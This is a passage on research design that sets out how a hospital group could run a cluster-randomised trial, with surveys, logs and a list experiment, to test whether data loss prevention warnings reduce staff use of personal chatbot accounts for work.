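An organisation with several thousand staff could find out whether a control works. A hospital group, for example, could test whether on-screen warnings reduce the use of personal chatbot accounts. It would first install the data loss prevention software on all work computers and tell staff about it. For two months, the software would log visits to personal accounts and sensitive text entered into them, but show no warnings. Outside researchers would then survey all staff anonymously, asking whether they had used a personal chatbot account for work in the past four weeks on any device, including their own phones, and whether they had entered patient information.

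The group would then pair wards and offices with similar work and similar chatbot use, and toss a coin to decide which unit in each pair would start to see warnings. After six months, the researchers would repeat the survey and compare the change in the two sets of units. If news of a data leak reduced personal chatbot use everywhere, use should fall in both sets, and the researchers would not attribute that fall to the warnings.

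Randomising whole units is better than randomising individuals, because a nurse who sees a warning may tell a colleague in the control group. If that colleague also changes their behaviour, the trial will underestimate the warning's effect. The UC San Diego trial could randomise individuals more safely because each training page appeared only to the person who had clicked.

Choosing whole units rather than individuals requires a larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24% of staff, a trial would need about 855 answers from each set if every person behaved independently. But people in the same ward tend to behave alike, so each extra answer from a ward provides less new information. If 50 people answered in each unit and colleagues' behaviour was only slightly correlated (0.02), the number of answers needed would roughly double, which means about 34 units in each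 set. A large hospital group or government department could manage that, but a small agency would have to join others.

The logs and the survey answer different questions, and the hospital needs both:

| Change in units with warnings, relative to the others | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Logs fall, survey falls | Some staff stopped using personal accounts |
| Logs fall, survey stays the same | Staff moved to their phones |
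| Logs stay the same, survey falls | Staff became less willing to admit it |
| Logs and survey stay the same | The warnings had little effect |

The first explanation is not certain, since staff could both move to their phones and become less honest. The researchers could check honesty with a list experiment. They would give a random half of the staff four harmless statements, such as "I worked a weekend this month", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half would get the same four plus "I used a personal chatbot account for work this month". If the first half averaged 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference would mean that about 30% of staff had used a personal account, without any individual having to admit it. With around 1,700 people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly ten points either way. The experiment therefore couldn't measure a six-point fall, but it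 could show whether, say, half the users were denying it when asked directly.

The hospital would have to promise not to use the logs or survey answers to punish anyone during the trial, as the medical centre did when it tested its warning emails. Both sets of units would have logging, so the trial would measure the effect of the warnings but not of the monitoring. To test monitoring, the hospital would have to leave some units without it and rely on the survey alone there. With about 34 more units, it could add a third set whose managers hold a 20-minute discussion of the chatbot rules in person, since staff can close an online page after ten seconds.
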